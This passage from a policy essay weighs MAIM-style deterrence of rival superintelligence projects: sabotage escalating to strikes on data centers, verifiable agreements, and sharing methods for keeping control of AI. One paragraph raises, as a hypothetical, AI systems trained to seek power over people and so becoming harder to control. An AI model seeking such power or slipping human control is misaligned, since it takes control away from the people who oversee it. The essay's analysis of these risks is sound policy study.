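Sabotage could also escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues treat missiles as a last resort, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI may become very good at finding and fixing the flaws that hackers exploit, and that companies will improve their physical security. If milder sabotage stopped working, a country would have to choose between accepting a rival's project and bombing it. It might also misjudge what a data center contained and bomb the wrong one.

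They also raise a less familiar danger. A country that relied on AI to police its rivals might train its systems to seek power over other people, which could make those systems harder to control. They are unsure how much MAIM would add to this danger, since governments would want AI that favored their side anyway. Overall, they think deterrence might buy useful time, but that nobody yet knows whether it would be safer than the alternatives. A race also carries a risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say whether that risk is greater than deterrence's.

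Unrestricted competition is no safer if these objections to sabotage are right. If sabotage cannot stop a bid for monopoly, a government has more reason to fear its rival's data centers and to want another way of limiting them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that both sides can verify, with severe economic sanctions for violations. Small, hidden projects would be a problem for such agreements too, but a mistaken accusation would be less likely to start a war.

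Washington could share methods for keeping control of superintelligence with its rivals without agreeing on any limit. Rendall and colleagues recommend this because no country benefits if its rival loses control. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. The Action Plan already supports research on controlling AI, and the government could publish the results that would not also help China build more capable systems.
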